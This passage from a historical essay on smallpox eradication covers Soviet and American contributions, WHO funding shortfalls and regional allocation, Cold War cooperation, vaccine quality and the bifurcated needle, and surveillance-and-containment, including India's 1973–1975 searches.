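If the Soviet gifts were all vaccine and the accounts valued it at the average price, valuing it at production cost instead would raise their total to between $15.5 million and $20.7 million. But the accounts seem to have valued Soviet vaccine below the average price. The Soviet Union supplied more than 60 percent of the 407 million doses that countries gave through WHO, and the accounts put those gifts at $3.5 million, or at most $14.50 per 1,000 doses. At that price, the corrected total is $18 million to $24 million, which would place the Soviet Union ahead of Sweden and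 close to the United States. The American total would also rise, but by less, because vaccine made up a smaller part of it. Soviet laboratories produced on a much larger scale than most and may have had lower costs, in which case the corrected Soviet total is too high.

From 1958 to 1979, the Soviet Union donated more than 1.4 billion doses under agreements with individual countries, which would be worth $42 million to $56 million at production cost. That 22-year total is not directly comparable with the American $25 million, which covers only the 13 years from 1967, when the accounts begin.

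The Soviet Union supplied 60 percent of the doses donated through WHO, but not most of the vaccine that the programme used. Total donations through WHO averaged 31 million doses a year, while laboratories in the endemic regions were making about 250 million a year by 1971. Burma became self-sufficient in 1969 and Indonesia in 1970, and by 1973 Iran was providing most of what Pakistan needed. Soviet vaccine mattered most before then, especially in Asia, where several countries could not yet make enough of their own.

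### Why the money nearly ran out

Barrett calculates that the United States could have paid the entire international cost of eradication and still gained far more than it spent. Its gain of $150 million a year was worth $5 billion at a 3 percent discount rate, or 50 times the $100 million needed. He concludes that eradication must have been a Nash equilibrium, since one country had reason to pay even if no other did. In theory, he notes, free riding should therefore not have held up the aid.

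Even so, the money came in slowly. Henderson later recalled that donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash during the programme's first seven years. Total international spending fell from $7.5 million in 1969 to $5.0 million in 1973, when five endemic countries remained. It then rose to $13.3 million in 1975, as the campaigns in India and Bangladesh proved far harder than the staff had expected. Sweden gave more than $9 million for India, and Sweden, Norway and Denmark together gave more than $5 million for Bangladesh.

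In July 1975 the smallpox staff in Geneva were still short of money. For 1976 they needed $1.56 million beyond the regular budget and had $345,000 in sight. The gaps for 1975, 1976 and 1977 added up to $2.85 million, about as much as smallpox had been costing the United States every week. In February 1976 Ethiopia was the only country with known smallpox. Henderson wrote that there was no money to run Ethiopia's programme beyond April or May, and that funds for Bangladesh, where health workers still had to search for hidden cases, would last only until the end of March. "One would have expected all sorts of support at this time", he added.

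Barrett suggests that the United States may have held back because it expected others to contribute and thought that everyone should pay, since everyone would benefit. Barrett's other possible explanation is that the gains, though huge, were spread so thinly within each country that no group had enough at stake to lobby for eradication, even though none opposed it.

As the first explanation shows, the argument from equilibrium does not establish which country will pay or when, even though one country would gain by paying the whole bill. Aid to the last endemic countries was a single-best-effort good, so each possible donor had reason to wait for another. Waiting was risky because it gave the virus time to return to countries that had eliminated it. Global Policy traces the problem to the lack of institutions that reward cooperation, and suggests that strong public opinion could largely substitute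 for a global sovereign. WHO's assessed budget was already such an institution, but it covered only a third of the international cost.

The pattern of giving fits the second explanation. Programme staff had to appeal personally, and often repeatedly, for every contribution, and WHO had no full-time fundraiser. The Scandinavian cash that rescued the campaigns in Asia came from development aid that those governments had already set aside for India and Bangladesh. There is little sign that the donors gave it to end their own vaccination costs.

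Doubt about eradication was another obstacle, because WHO's expensive malaria campaign was failing. UNICEF, the UN children's fund, had supported that campaign and decided not to back another attempt at eradication. It gave $427,878 for smallpox up to 1972 and nothing after that. The United Nations Development Programme gave $299,344.

A government that weighed only its own costs and benefits could have justified refusing to pay only if it thought success very unlikely. At a benefit-cost ratio of 50:1, paying the whole bill was worthwhile for the United States if it saw even a 2 percent chance that the money would bring success. In 1966 the return looked smaller because the American government estimated its vaccination costs at only $20 million a year. With that estimate and the forecast of $48.5 million in aid, the required chance was about 7 percent. By 1975 the better estimate had been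 published and most of the world was free of smallpox, but donations were still almost as hard to obtain as before.

By then, however, the United States had less to gain than Barrett's figure implies. It had stopped routine childhood vaccination in 1972, when the danger from the vaccine had come to exceed the danger of imported smallpox, so it was already saving part of the $150 million a year before Bangladesh and Ethiopia were free of the disease. The remaining saving was still large compared with a gap of less than $3 million, but each success elsewhere had made the last countries seem less urgent to the richest donor.

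### Money in the wrong regions

WHO's money did not always go to the countries that were furthest behind. The Assembly's allocation went mostly to four regional offices. A regional director could move money between projects within the region, but only the Director-General could move it from one region to another, and he seldom did.

At first the regions with the most smallpox could not spend their full share of the money. In 1967 the South-East Asia office had $815,030 and spent $295,281, because it had few plans ready and no full-time smallpox adviser. Its director agreed to release money for use elsewhere, and some went to Brazil, but the director for Africa refused to release any.

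By 1969 most programmes were running, and money was scarce. Henderson asked the office for the Americas to return the favour, since Brazil was the only endemic country left there, but the office declined. In 1970 his staff spent months agreeing new funding shares with the regional offices, but the Director-General would not approve them. Henderson then argued more narrowly that the Americas had $569,000 budgeted for smallpox but could usefully spend at most $300,000. The region's director accepted the analysis but wanted something in exchange, because he needed more money for malaria. The Director-General left the shares for 1971 unchanged.

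From 1972 WHO no longer set aside a fixed sum for smallpox, and each regional director decided how much of the region's money to spend on it. That year, the first full year without smallpox in the Americas, WHO's office there still spent $482,000 on the programme. South-East Asia, which included India, Nepal and newly reinfected Bangladesh, spent $787,000, less than a quarter of the total. The Americas still needed some money because health workers had to watch for cases they had missed, but an extra dollar could do far more for eradication in India than in Brazil.

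Spending in South-East Asia rose to $1.5 million in 1975, but total smallpox funding from WHO's regular budget did not keep up with prices. In 1967 dollars, it fell from $2.7 million a year around 1970 to $2.1 million in 1975. In November 1974 the Director-General appealed to governments for an extra $3.3 million, stressing the priority WHO gave to the work. His next budget proposal cut WHO's own smallpox allocations by 29 percent. Henderson learned of the cut from the printed budget and warned the Director-General that WHO's Executive Board would probably ask about it. Board members did ask, but the cut was not reversed.

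Part of the most flexible money at headquarters in Geneva came from funds that the regions had not spent. At the end of 1967, the unspent African funds went back to headquarters, and the finance division helped Henderson's unit keep them for smallpox. The unit used them to cover costs it had already paid from the special account for voluntary gifts, which restored that account's balance. Unlike regular funds, money in the account could be carried over from year to year and spent in any country. The unit did this almost every year, which gave it a small emergency reserve that no regional director controlled.

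## How the United States and the Soviet Union came to support the same programme

The United States and the Soviet Union were probably the two largest donors to smallpox eradication, if donated vaccine is valued at its production cost. During the same years, they were competing for influence in many of the countries where smallpox was endemic. The Soviet Union proposed eradication in 1958, but the United States did not publicly commit to it until 1965.

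### Why Moscow proposed eradication

The Soviet Union and its allies walked out of WHO in 1948, complaining that it sent too little help to Eastern Europe. WHO's Constitution has no provision for leaving, so it still counted them as members, but they were absent when Brock Chisholm proposed eradication in 1953. After Stalin's death Nikita Khrushchev sought "peaceful coexistence" with the West, and in 1958 a Soviet delegation attended the Assembly for the first time in ten years.

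The Assembly met that year in Minneapolis, and Viktor Zhdanov, the deputy health minister, tailored his speech to the American setting. Manela recounts that he quoted an 1806 letter in which Thomas Jefferson told Edward Jenner that future nations would know only from history that "the loathsome small-pox has existed". The official minutes give the phrase as "this disgusting smallpox disease", apparently because it was translated into Russian and back.

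The idea was Zhdanov's own, according to *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958–1966*. He had run Soviet disease control since 1951. The Soviet Union had already stopped smallpox within its borders, and before that guinea worm disease in its Central Asian republics. These successes led him to look for other infections that a short, expensive effort could remove, saving money in the long run.

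Smallpox kept entering the Soviet Union across its southern border. The country had 537 imported cases from 1950 to 1957, an average of 67 a year. Even a few dozen cases a year obliged the government to keep vaccinating the whole population, and Zhdanov argued that a worldwide campaign would cost less than doing so indefinitely. Some later accounts put the imported cases at hundreds a year. One of them, *Smallpox Eradication*, a case study that the Center for Strategic and International Studies produced with the Brookings Institution, also traces the cases to India and Pakistan, whereas the official history traces them to Afghanistan and Iran. The official history is more plausible, since of these four countries only Afghanistan and Iran bordered the Soviet Union.

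Prestige was another motive. Soviet leaders had long presented the control of disease as an achievement of the regime, and Zhdanov was offering the world Soviet methods, centred on compulsory vaccination. The proposal also gave Moscow a project of its own. Since 1955 WHO had been running a campaign to eradicate malaria, which relied heavily on American money and gave the Soviet Union no role. Soviet officials saw that campaign as an American bid for influence in poor countries, and Manela thinks they had good grounds.

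Zhdanov's report to the Assembly allowed ten years for complete eradication. The accompanying draft resolution allowed four or five, and in 1959 Zhdanov spoke of two or three. By then the Soviet Union was making 100 million doses of heat-resistant vaccine a year and, Zhdanov said, could make three times as many.

Bhattacharya and Campani found that Soviet officials had privately shown a draft of their resolution to supporters at WHO headquarters in March 1958. The draft asked for a special section at headquarters to help countries with smallpox, but the resolution the Soviet delegation presented in June did not include that request. In committee, delegates from Ecuador and the Netherlands said smallpox eradication was as important as malaria eradication. The Australian and Swiss delegates wanted countries where smallpox was endemic to commit resources first.

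The historian Nancy Stepan attributes the favourable vote to a general wish to welcome the Soviet Union back. Bhattacharya and Campani find this too simple, because delegates also had the severe outbreaks of 1957 and 1958 in mind. Both motives could easily influence the vote in 1958, since the resolution did not oblige any government to spend money.

### Why Washington held back

The United States was WHO's largest contributor and had put its money and reputation into the campaign against malaria. Its delegation showed little enthusiasm in 1958 for the Soviet proposal to eradicate smallpox and said nothing in the 1959 debate, though the final vote was unanimous. That September, American officials preparing for Khrushchev's visit suggested in a briefing paper that the United States welcome Soviet support for the malaria campaign instead.

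Rivalry does not fully explain this coolness. The United States had also opposed Chisholm's proposal in 1953, when no Soviet delegation was present. Britain, Australia, India and Pakistan were among the others that opposed it, arguing that smallpox was a regional or even local problem and that too little was known.

The silence ended before 1965. The United States helped to pay for India's national campaign and supported smaller ones in Bolivia and Iran. In 1963 an American delegate, C. L. Williams, pointed out that WHO planned to spend only $227,100 on smallpox the following year, and argued that the regular budget should cover the foreign aid required, then estimated at $10 million. His proposal did not win a majority. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union joined Australia, Chile, India and Liberia in sponsoring a resolution that called for a proper plan. Health officials from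 the two powers were therefore working towards the same goal a year before President Lyndon Johnson said anything about it.

Soviet delegates complained about WHO's work on smallpox throughout these years. In 1961 V. N. Butrov observed that only one regional chapter of WHO's annual report dealt seriously with the disease. A year later S. S. Marennikova regretted that WHO had not taken up Soviet offers of specialists. P. M. Kaul, an Assistant Director-General, replied that countries needed vaccinators and organisation more than experts. Zhdanov then pressed WHO into attempting its first list of countries where smallpox was endemic. Of the 44 it counted in 1963, 14 were running eradication programmes, 22 had programmes only on paper and 8 had done nothing.

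### Johnson's commitment

By the early 1960s the malaria campaign was failing because mosquitoes had become resistant to the insecticide DDT. In 1962 James Watt, who ran the international office of the US Public Health Service, asked fellow members of the American Public Health Association which diseases the country should help to eradicate. Several chose smallpox. One thought smallpox could "almost certainly" be eradicated, but malaria only "perhaps".

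The experts got their political opportunity in 1965. The escalating war in Vietnam was damaging America's reputation in poor countries, and Johnson's administration wanted to show that it believed in international cooperation. The United Nations had named 1965 International Cooperation Year, and WHO had chosen smallpox as the theme of World Health Day on 7 April. Watt and a colleague, Benjamin Blood, proposed a presidential message for the day. According to the official history, nothing came of the proposal, but Manela, citing correspondence in Johnson's papers, reports that the White House issued the text with minor changes.

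Johnson made a more definite statement on 18 May, while the Assembly was meeting in Geneva. He called the technical problems of eradication "minimal" and said the United States was ready to work with other countries "to see that smallpox is a thing of the past by 1975". Eradication suited the occasion because it was fairly cheap and nobody objected to it.

The statement did not guarantee any money. The largest American contribution grew out of a measles programme. In 1961 American researchers tested a new measles vaccine in Upper Volta, now Burkina Faso, and by 1965 the American aid agency had promised measles campaigns to eleven countries in the region. The agency asked the Communicable Disease Center (CDC), the federal disease-control agency, for technical help. Donald Henderson, then at the CDC, thought that the countries could not afford to keep up measles control once the aid stopped,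 but that smallpox eradication could be permanent.

Two months after Johnson's statement, the CDC proposed a combined smallpox and measles programme for all of western and central Africa. The proposal went well beyond what the aid agency had planned or the American delegation had pledged in Geneva, but Johnson's staff supported it, and the White House announced a plan for 18 countries in November. African governments also took advantage of the pledge. Upper Volta's health minister, Paul Lambin, heard of it at the Assembly and raised it with aid officials in Washington, which helped convince them that there was demand for eradication.

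An article from the Science History Institute dates the American change of mind to 1966 and attributes it partly to two scares. A boy from Brazil carried smallpox through New York to Toronto, and a woman from Ghana fell ill in Washington with what turned out to be a different illness. The article adds that the State Department told its delegates to support a smallpox budget without openly supporting eradication. That instruction is hard to reconcile with the president's public endorsement of eradication the year before, or with the delegation's attempt in 1966 to reduce the smallpox budget. Fear of imported cases may well have strengthened American support, but the United States had already committed itself to eradication.

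### A weapon against communism

Johnson presented international cooperation as a struggle "not of man against man, but of man against nature", and as a way around the Cold War. American officials often justified health aid differently at home. Manela quotes an undated speech from the files of Joseph Califano, one of Johnson's aides, on the country's "worldwide offensive against disease". The speaker argued from self-interest rather than "humanity and brotherhood", and said that "the best breeding place for Communism is disease and poverty". The speaker added that medical help could pass through any "Iron or Bamboo curtain" to reach people's minds, and that an ally "doubled up by disease" was of little use in the fight.

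The aid also had commercial aims. The aid agency required its programmes to buy American equipment, and officials hoped healthier countries would become better customers. CSIS quotes Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the United Nations, as saying in 1957 that working through the organisation earned the United States credit for "altruism instead of power politics".

Taken literally, the anti-communist argument implied that the Soviet Union was hurting its own cause by donating vaccine. Nobody had to resolve this contradiction, because the work was the same and protected people equally well whether its purpose was to keep a village from communism or to improve relations with Moscow.

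### Working together

Henderson moved to Geneva in the autumn of 1966 to lead the programme but stayed on the CDC's payroll. Senior WHO officials had insisted on an American. In Manela's account, they expected the United States to lead and fund a venture they thought might fail. The Soviet government objected that eradication had been a Soviet initiative and that a Russian should run it.

In May 1967 Henderson asked Dmitry Venediktov, the head of the Soviet delegation, for continued gifts of vaccine. By Henderson's account, Venediktov replied that the Soviets had "checked you out", had found an honest man and a good scientist, and would give their full support. Venediktov could promise vaccine for only one year at a time, but he explained that once the planners had set a production quota, factories would probably go on meeting it every year. The gifts had begun in 1958, so VOA (2009), the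 American government's broadcaster, gives Henderson too much credit when it presents the Soviet vaccine as a result of his diplomacy, though he did have to keep the gifts coming.

Some of the Soviet vaccine was ineffective. Henderson raised this privately with the Soviets and worked with them on quality controls. In a confidential memorandum of October 1968, he told WHO colleagues that such problems should "not be openly discussed" and that time and persistence would settle them "quietly and effectively". He also took care to credit the Soviet Union with starting the programme. When the Soviets wanted more of their own people employed, he went to Moscow to help review the candidates.

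The two powers also divided some of the scientific work. The Research Institute for Viral Preparations in Moscow and the CDC's laboratory in Atlanta shared the advanced analysis of specimens from the field, so neither country had to rely entirely on the other's results.

Before each Assembly, Henderson reported to the American and Soviet delegations. They kept smallpox on the agenda, which let him raise problems and embarrass countries that had made little progress. American and Soviet diplomats in endemic countries also pressed uncooperative officials in national health services and WHO's regional offices. Because both embassies asked for the same thing, a government had little to gain by playing one power off against the other.

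Henderson recalled only one real failure in the two countries' cooperation. Near the end of the campaign, a Swedish doctor circulated a passage about the importance of the "final inch" of any task from *The First Circle*, a novel by the Soviet dissident Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn. The phrase caught on among staff searching for the last cases in the Horn of Africa. Ivan Ladnyi, the Soviet co-author of the programme's final report, insisted on leaving out both the quotation and Solzhenitsyn's name.

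In a 1998 article, Henderson called eradication a "Cold War victory". In a 2008 interview with the Bulletin of the World Health Organization, he said that the United States and the Soviet Union had "cooperated fully" and that no single country could have carried out the programme. Manela suspects that Henderson made the relationship sound smoother than it was, and finds it "more fraught and fragile" in the archives. Henderson's 1968 memorandum supports this reading, as it shows that he had deliberately kept disputes out of public view.

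### Why the collaboration held

Manela thinks the collaboration would have been unlikely without WHO. The organisation let the two governments cooperate without dealing with each other as allies, and it could take the credit that neither would have conceded to the other. Credit was the main thing they were competing for. Both benefited from the disease work itself, since a Soviet dose used in India made Americans slightly safer and American work in Nigeria did the same for Soviet citizens. But if the programme had belonged to one of them, the other would have improved its rival's reputation by contributing.

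WHO could serve as a meeting place even without enthusiasm among its leaders. Marcolino Candau, the Director-General, was a malaria specialist who feared that a second failed eradication campaign would ruin the organisation's standing. Henderson remembered him as an opponent working behind the scenes, but Isao Arita, Henderson's Japanese colleague and successor, described him as defending the goal before WHO's Executive Board in 1966. Karel Raška, a Czechoslovak epidemiologist who took charge of communicable diseases at WHO, supported eradication inside the secretariat and persuaded Candau to set up a separate smallpox unit in 1965. That autumn Raška, Arita and Henderson worked on the plan for the Intensified Programme. Raška, from the Soviet bloc, and Henderson, an American, could do this as WHO colleagues without any agreement between their governments.

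Manela also stresses that political leaders paid little attention to the programme once they had approved it. Smallpox vaccine gave them little leverage over poor countries, whereas Johnson had tried to use food aid to put pressure on India. Middle-ranking officials such as Henderson and Venediktov could therefore settle matters between themselves. David Sencer, the CDC's director, diverted staff and money to Bangladesh, arguing that this protected Americans, and few people questioned it. But the same inattention meant that leaders did not step in when the programme ran short of money in 1975 and 1976.

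Finally, officials in both countries believed that modern science could remake poor societies. They disagreed about how to organise an economy but agreed on the purpose of vaccines. Scientists from the two countries had already cooperated on polio in this spirit. In 1956 the American virologist Albert Sabin visited Moscow, and the State Department later let him send virus samples there, although the Defense Department warned that they could be used as weapons. By the end of 1960 Soviet health workers had given Sabin's vaccine to more than 90 million people, mostly children.

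None of this required general trust. The Soviet Union was secretly developing smallpox as a weapon during the same years.

### Progress before the superpowers agreed

Most of this explanation concerns the years after 1965, but smallpox was already declining before then. From 1960 to 1965, WHO and its regional office for the Americas together spent between $76,118 and $188,351 a year on eradication, not counting donated vaccine. The smallpox staff in Geneva was one medical officer and a secretary, while the malaria division had 28 professionals. WHO sent full-time smallpox advisers to only five countries, with a combined population of under 40 million.

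Even so, 29 countries and territories where smallpox was endemic in 1959 had stopped its spread by 1967. The number of endemic countries fell by only 28, because the disease became endemic again in South Africa. About 860 million people lived in the 29 in 1959, more than three quarters of them in China. China was outside WHO and eliminated smallpox around 1961. WHO headquarters knew so little about these successes that its reports were too pessimistic.

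Bhattacharya and Campani argue that the Intensified Programme relied on this early work for evidence that eradication was possible and for administrative links. They also argue that accounts centred on the Cold War and the United States obscure this contribution. Arita similarly called these years the "preparatory phase", while Henderson wrote that the programme struggled until the Americans came in. Governments also had motives unrelated to the superpowers. Brazil's military rulers, who had seized power in 1964, wanted international recognition, and a large smallpox campaign was a way to get it.

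The figures support only part of this case. According to the official history, several countries, including China, Iraq, Malaysia and Thailand, were already close to stopping transmission in 1959, so little of their success can be credited to the Assembly's votes. National effort and Soviet help were also not always enough. Of the eight countries the Soviet Union had offered to assist by early 1959, Burma, Cambodia and Iraq were free of endemic smallpox by 1967, but Ghana, Guinea, India, Indonesia and Pakistan were not. India was receiving about 100 million Soviet doses a year and still had most of the world's reported cases. The early campaigns had shown that eradication was feasible, but had left the harder countries to the Intensified Programme.

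### Was the rivalry a cause, a help or an obstacle?

In a case study seeking lessons for the United States and China, CSIS attributes the cooperation to WHO's facilitation, the fit between eradication and each superpower's interests, and the freedom of health experts to work apart from politics. It concludes that the Cold War at first prevented collaboration and later became "a major driver" of eradication. Manela calls it a paradox that competition over poor countries produced perhaps the most successful collaboration of the Cold War. The historian Bob Reinhardt gives the United States a larger role. According to his critics Bhattacharya and Campani, he treats the Intensified Programme as an extension of America's Cold War battlefields and barely mentions the 1958 vote.

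Rivalry was an obstacle at first, keeping the Soviet Union out of WHO for a decade and giving Washington a reason to ignore the Soviet proposal. But it also helped, because Zhdanov made the proposal partly to challenge American influence, and Johnson accepted it partly to repair America's image.

The evidence that rivalry caused eradication is weaker. Both countries would have gained from ending smallpox even if they had been friends. But the United States was already paying for routine vaccination in 1958 and did not publicly commit to eradication until 1965. Two important changes in between were the failure of the malaria campaign and the war in Vietnam, and only the war was part of Cold War politics. Rivalry may therefore better explain when the two governments acted than why eradication benefited them.

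CSIS also overstates the superpowers' role in saying that the United States "spearheaded" the Intensified Programme. In 1966 both superpowers argued for a smaller WHO budget, but votes from poor countries secured the full amount for smallpox. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980* records that donated vaccine was continually in short supply even after both powers supported the programme.

Manela's judgement that the programme could hardly have begun without American money and Soviet vaccine is more persuasive, especially for western Africa and for Asia before local laboratories could make enough vaccine. But even if the programme needed both contributions, it does not follow that the two countries had to be rivals to make them.

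Working together on smallpox did not make the two countries less hostile either. When the World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated in May 1980, Soviet troops had been in Afghanistan for five months.

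## How vaccine, method and foreign staff made elimination possible in poor countries

Soviet vaccine and American money could end smallpox only in countries whose health services could use them. From 1967, more reliable vaccine, a simple needle and a new method of stopping outbreaks reduced how much the weakest health services had to do.

### Vaccine that stayed potent

Liquid smallpox vaccine had to stay cold from the laboratory to the patient. Most industrialised countries kept using it with little difficulty, but in endemic countries refrigerators broke down, the electricity failed and clinics ran out of kerosene. The programme therefore used freeze-dried vaccine and tried to limit its time at outdoor temperatures to 30 days. It often spent longer, but *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980* reports that at least 95 percent of first vaccinations usually still succeeded with vaccine left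 uncooled for six to nine months.

Those results depended on properly made vaccine. Planners had assumed there was enough of it until a detailed survey in 1967 showed there was not. Many laboratories did not test whether their vaccine stayed stable, and some judged its potency only by vaccinating a group of young children. When WHO's two reference laboratories tested samples, much of the vaccine from developing countries and some from industrialised ones fell below international standards. Some of the many vaccinations that governments had reported before 1967 had therefore given no protection.

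WHO's smallpox unit concentrated on vaccine laboratories in the most populous endemic countries. Techniques varied widely between laboratories, so in 1968 WHO brought experienced producers together to write a common manual. Consultants then visited the laboratories repeatedly, and WHO supplied the equipment they recommended. The Dutch National Institute of Public Health in Bilthoven sent laboratories seed virus to grow their vaccine from and reference samples to compare it with. The two reference laboratories checked the batches of new producers.

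Testing the vaccine's heat stability also became faster. The standard test kept vaccine at 37 °C for four weeks, but in 1969 Isao Arita and his colleagues found that batches still potent after an hour at 100 °C also passed the four-week test.

By 1971 all the vaccine used in national programmes outside Brazil met international standards, but some laboratories never produced enough good vaccine. Kenya could supply several of its neighbours by late 1968, while Nigeria's laboratory produced only a few satisfactory experimental batches. An attempt to set up a laboratory in what is now Pakistan failed because of administrative problems.

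Despite these failures, no programme had to suspend work for lack of vaccine, because WHO kept a reserve of donated vaccine in Geneva and could send it within 72 hours of a request. Stocks in some countries still fell to one or two weeks' supply.

### The jet injector and the bifurcated needle

The jet injector, a gun that forced vaccine into the skin under pressure, needed only a third as much vaccine as the older instruments, which scratched or pressed it in. It could vaccinate 1,000 to 1,500 people an hour if enough gathered in one place, but most rural people lived in small, scattered settlements, so the teams spent much of the day travelling. Two vaccinators with injectors averaged 1,500 to 3,000 people a day, about as many as three vaccinators with the new needles. The injectors were also hard to maintain and repair.

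The bifurcated needle held a drop of vaccine between two prongs. WHO dates its development to 1961, but the programme introduced it only in 1968, along with a repeated-puncture technique that Henderson and Arita had devised. A thousand needles cost $5, and vaccinators could sterilise and reuse them. In 10 to 15 minutes, a villager could learn to mix the vaccine and use the needle.

Each vaccination with the needle took about a quarter of the usual amount of vaccine. In practice the saving was smaller, because a vial now held enough for roughly 100 people and vaccinators had to discard whatever remained at the end of the day. The official history estimates that each conventional dose supplied by WHO vaccinated about two people, not four.

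### Why high coverage was not always enough

WHO originally planned to vaccinate 80 percent of the population in each endemic country. This figure is close to the critical vaccination level for smallpox, but it was not based on any scientific evidence. In 1964 a WHO expert committee raised the target to 100 percent, because smallpox persisted in parts of India that had reported enough vaccinations to cover 80 percent of their people.

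Those reports did not reliably show how many people were immune. The Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox* describes vaccinators in India who filled their quotas by revaccinating schoolchildren, while children outside school went unprotected. In parts of western Nigeria, reported vaccinations equalled 80 percent of the population, but surveys found vaccination scars on fewer than 40 percent.

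Even high coverage could leave enough people unprotected for the virus to spread. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* cites a 1969 survey in Central Java, where more than 95 percent of 23 million people had been vaccinated. The province still had over 1,700 cases that year, nearly all among people the vaccinators had missed. Five percent of 23 million is more than a million people, and if they live close together the virus can circulate among them.

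### How surveillance and containment worked

Surveillance and containment directed vaccine to the people most likely to catch smallpox next. It had five steps:

1. Every clinic and hospital reported its smallpox cases each week, and sent a report even when it had none.
2. A mobile team visited each reported outbreak and searched for further cases. In Brazil, the investigation of one reported case uncovered 50 others on average.
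3. The team isolated patients, preferably at home, because hospitals often spread the infection to other patients, visitors and staff.
4. It vaccinated the household, other contacts and people living nearby.
5. It asked where each patient had caught the disease, then looked for the earlier cases and any outbreaks that had started from them.

Smallpox suited this method unusually well because it spread slowly and only from people with a visible rash. Villagers could recognise the rash, and vaccination could still protect a contact who had been infected recently. With two weeks between cases, one chain of infection produced at least 25 to 50 cases a year, so a country with 500 cases had at most 10 to 20 separate chains to break, a manageable number.

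Containment lowers the critical vaccination level. If it prevents a fraction f of the infections that each case would otherwise cause, it has the same effect as reducing R0 to (1 − f)R0, so the immune share of the population, p, only has to satisfy

p > 1 − 1/[(1 − f)R0]

With an R0 of 5, the threshold falls from 80 percent to 60 percent if containment prevents half of those infections, and to 33 percent if it prevents 70 percent. But a team can contain only the outbreaks it knows about, so the share it prevents depends heavily on reporting.

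### The evidence from Nigeria and western Africa

William Foege, a CDC doctor, tried containment in eastern Nigeria because he did not have enough vaccine for anything else. According to Emory University's *The smallpox chronicles*, a missionary asked him on 4 December 1966 to look at suspected cases in a remote area. Foege's team confirmed smallpox and then learned that no more supplies were coming.

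Lane, who also worked on the CDC's programme, dates the epidemic to early 1967 and places it in several communities in Ogoja Province. Foege asked friends and medical missionaries to use their small stocks of vaccine on patients' close contacts, and the outbreak soon ended. He told PRI (2013), an American radio network, that his team had vaccinated only a small fraction of the population and was surprised to see smallpox "disappear within weeks".

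PRI traces the idea to British proposals of the 1890s, and WHO's 1966 plan already included surveillance, which Henderson had run at the CDC. But WHO assumed in its handbook that countries with more than five reported cases per 100,000 people would need mass vaccination before they could investigate every outbreak. Foege's experience suggested that they could start investigating outbreaks immediately.

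Eastern Nigeria's results may have had more than one cause, however. Indiana University Libraries' *Nigeria and West Africa* reports that the CDC also credited an intensive vaccination campaign carried out in the city of Enugu before civil war broke out in 1967.

Smallpox also disappeared quickly from the wider region, but those results do not isolate the effect of containment either. The Center for Global Development reports that 17 of the 21 countries in western and central Africa were free of smallpox within two years, and attributes this to quick detection and containment. The region's last case was in May 1970, less than three and a half years after the campaign began. But the region's countries did not fully adopt surveillance and containment until late 1968, so mass vaccination probably did much of the early work. According to the official history, mass vaccination alone was enough,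 or would have been, in South America and most African countries, but not in Bangladesh, India, Indonesia or Pakistan.

Studies in East and West Pakistan from 1965 to 1968 provided better evidence of why containment worked. Even in heavily infected areas, cases occurred in clusters, and few chains of infection survived the season of low transmission. Breaking those chains in the low season prevented many cases in the next high season. In 1968 A. R. Rao used containment to stop transmission in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, but could not persuade the directors of other state programmes to copy it. Ciro de Quadros and his colleagues had the same experience in Brazil a year later.

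Mass vaccination was familiar and left little time for anything else. In 1972 the smallpox unit in Geneva proposed stopping it altogether, knowing that this was too extreme, in order to get governments to take containment seriously. The official history gives approximate dates for its full adoption in the larger endemic countries:

| Year | Country or region |
|---|---|
| Late 1968 | Western and central Africa |
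| 1969 | Afghanistan, Indonesia |
| 1970 | East Pakistan (now Bangladesh) |
| 1971 | Brazil, Ethiopia, Zaire |
| 1972 | Botswana, Sudan |
| 1973 | India, Nepal, Pakistan |
| 1977 | Somalia |

### India's searches

More than three quarters of Indians were already at least partly immune in 1967, but smallpox persisted in the crowded north. Local health workers often hid cases, and travellers carried the virus over long distances. In 1972–1973 India ran 10,800 trains a day, according to a case study by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health (2025). Health workers traced 6,227 outbreaks to a source in 1974 and 1975, and 18 percent of these began with infection from outside the state. In Ethiopia, only 2 percent came from outside the region.

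India Environment Portal's *A tale of two diseases* describes an earlier house-to-house search in Gulbarga, Karnataka, during a 1970 epidemic that infected 1,200 people and killed 123. It calls the operation India's first real success with containment in a densely populated area, although Rao's work in Tamil Nadu was earlier. In the summer of 1973, WHO and Indian staff designed much larger searches. Health workers from other programmes would stop their usual work for about a week, and each would visit one to three villages a day to ask about smallpox. Brilliant's *Management of Smallpox Eradication in India* describes the first trial of a statewide search, among 60 million people in West Bengal that autumn.

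The first round of searches in India found more than 10,000 cases. Supervisors reported that workers had visited 90 percent of villages, but separate surveillance teams found they had reached fewer than half. The programme then began checking every search, and its checkers eventually visited 3 million households in 107,000 villages each time. If workers had missed more than 15 percent of the villages in an area, they had to search it again. From the autumn of 1974, searchers went to every house instead of questioning selected people in each village. A national search could use more than 120,000 workers and, by one estimate, eight tonnes of paper.

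Finding outbreaks was of limited use while containment was weak. Until mid-1974, teams usually vaccinated a patient's household and about 30 households around it, then left, but smallpox often continued to spread. The programme then began to list every resident of an infected village and keep vaccinators there overnight to reach people who worked away during the day. Guards watched patients' houses, and other teams searched and vaccinated within 8 to 10 kilometres of the outbreak.

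In 1974, 25 to 30 percent of outbreaks still produced new cases more than 20 days after containment began, compared with only 5 percent in 1975. These figures are stronger evidence for strict containment than the fall in total cases, which was partly seasonal. India's last smallpox patient developed a rash on 24 May 1975.

### Was the 1974 epidemic real?

India's case numbers rose steeply soon after the searches began. The health minister, Karan Singh, reported 88,069 cases and 15,417 deaths for 1973, and 146,034 cases between 1 January and 14 July 1974 (Parliament of India, 1974). The total for 1974 was about 188,000 cases and 31,000 deaths.

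The epidemic embarrassed the government, which had tested a nuclear device in May 1974. Mahendra Dutta, an Indian health official, recalled in a Global Health Chronicles interview that *Newsweek* reported on smallpox in Bihar as "Another Explosion in India". He called the timing fortunate, because he had been struggling to get senior officials to act.

Better counting accounts for part of the increase from 1973 to 1974. The searches began in the autumn of 1973, after that year's main smallpox season, so 1974 was the first year they covered the months of heaviest transmission. The share of recorded patients who died barely changed, from 17.5 percent in 1973 to about 16.5 percent in 1974, but this does not show how much of the increase was real, because searchers found unreported deaths as well as unreported cases.

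Some of the increase was real, not just a result of better counting. Smallpox returned to parts of Madhya Pradesh that had been free of it, and infections linked to an industrial area in southern Bihar caused about 300 outbreaks in 11 states.

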